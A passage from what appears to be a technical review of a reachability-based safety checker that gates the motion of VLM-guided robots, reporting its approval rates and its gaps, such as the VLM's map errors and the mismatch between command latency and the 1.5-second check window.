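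Before either robot moves, a separate program computes the region that robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for bounded disturbances. The program approves the motion only if this region avoids every enlarged obstacle, stays inside the corridor and doesn't overlap the other robot's region. A detour around a person must pass the same three checks. If any check fails, the robot waits or stops.

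In 65 seconds of recorded operation, the program approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 decision cycles. The rate was 56.4% in an office with a clear path and 0% at the top of a stairwell. The stairwell had no obstacles, so only the corridor check kept the robot from driving down the stairs.

That result depends on the VLM, because the corridor is the floor that the VLM marked as traversable. If it had marked the stairs too, all three checks could have passed. The 361 cycles at the stairwell come from 12 seconds in one place, so they amount to a single test. Dwedar and colleagues acknowledge that VLM failures can produce wrong obstacles and corridors. They planned a comparison without the reachability check but report no numbers for it, so the tests don't show how many accidents the check prevented.

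The program therefore establishes that a motion fits the map, but the VLM still produces the map. Like CORE, the system treats unmarked floor as forbidden, which protects against some omissions but not against the VLM overlooking a person in the middle of the corridor. If the system also added LiDAR-detected obstacles that the VLM could not delete, the design would satisfy the add-only rule, and the same reachability check could then guarantee separation from everything the LiDAR detects.

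Outdated model answers are a problem here too. Dwedar and colleagues estimate that a full decision takes about 1.2 seconds, and they discard commands that arrive too late. But in the test with a moving person, a command stayed valid for 2 seconds after the image, while the check covered only 1.5 seconds of motion. The enlarged obstacles include an allowance for how far the robot moves during the delay, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in those 2 seconds.
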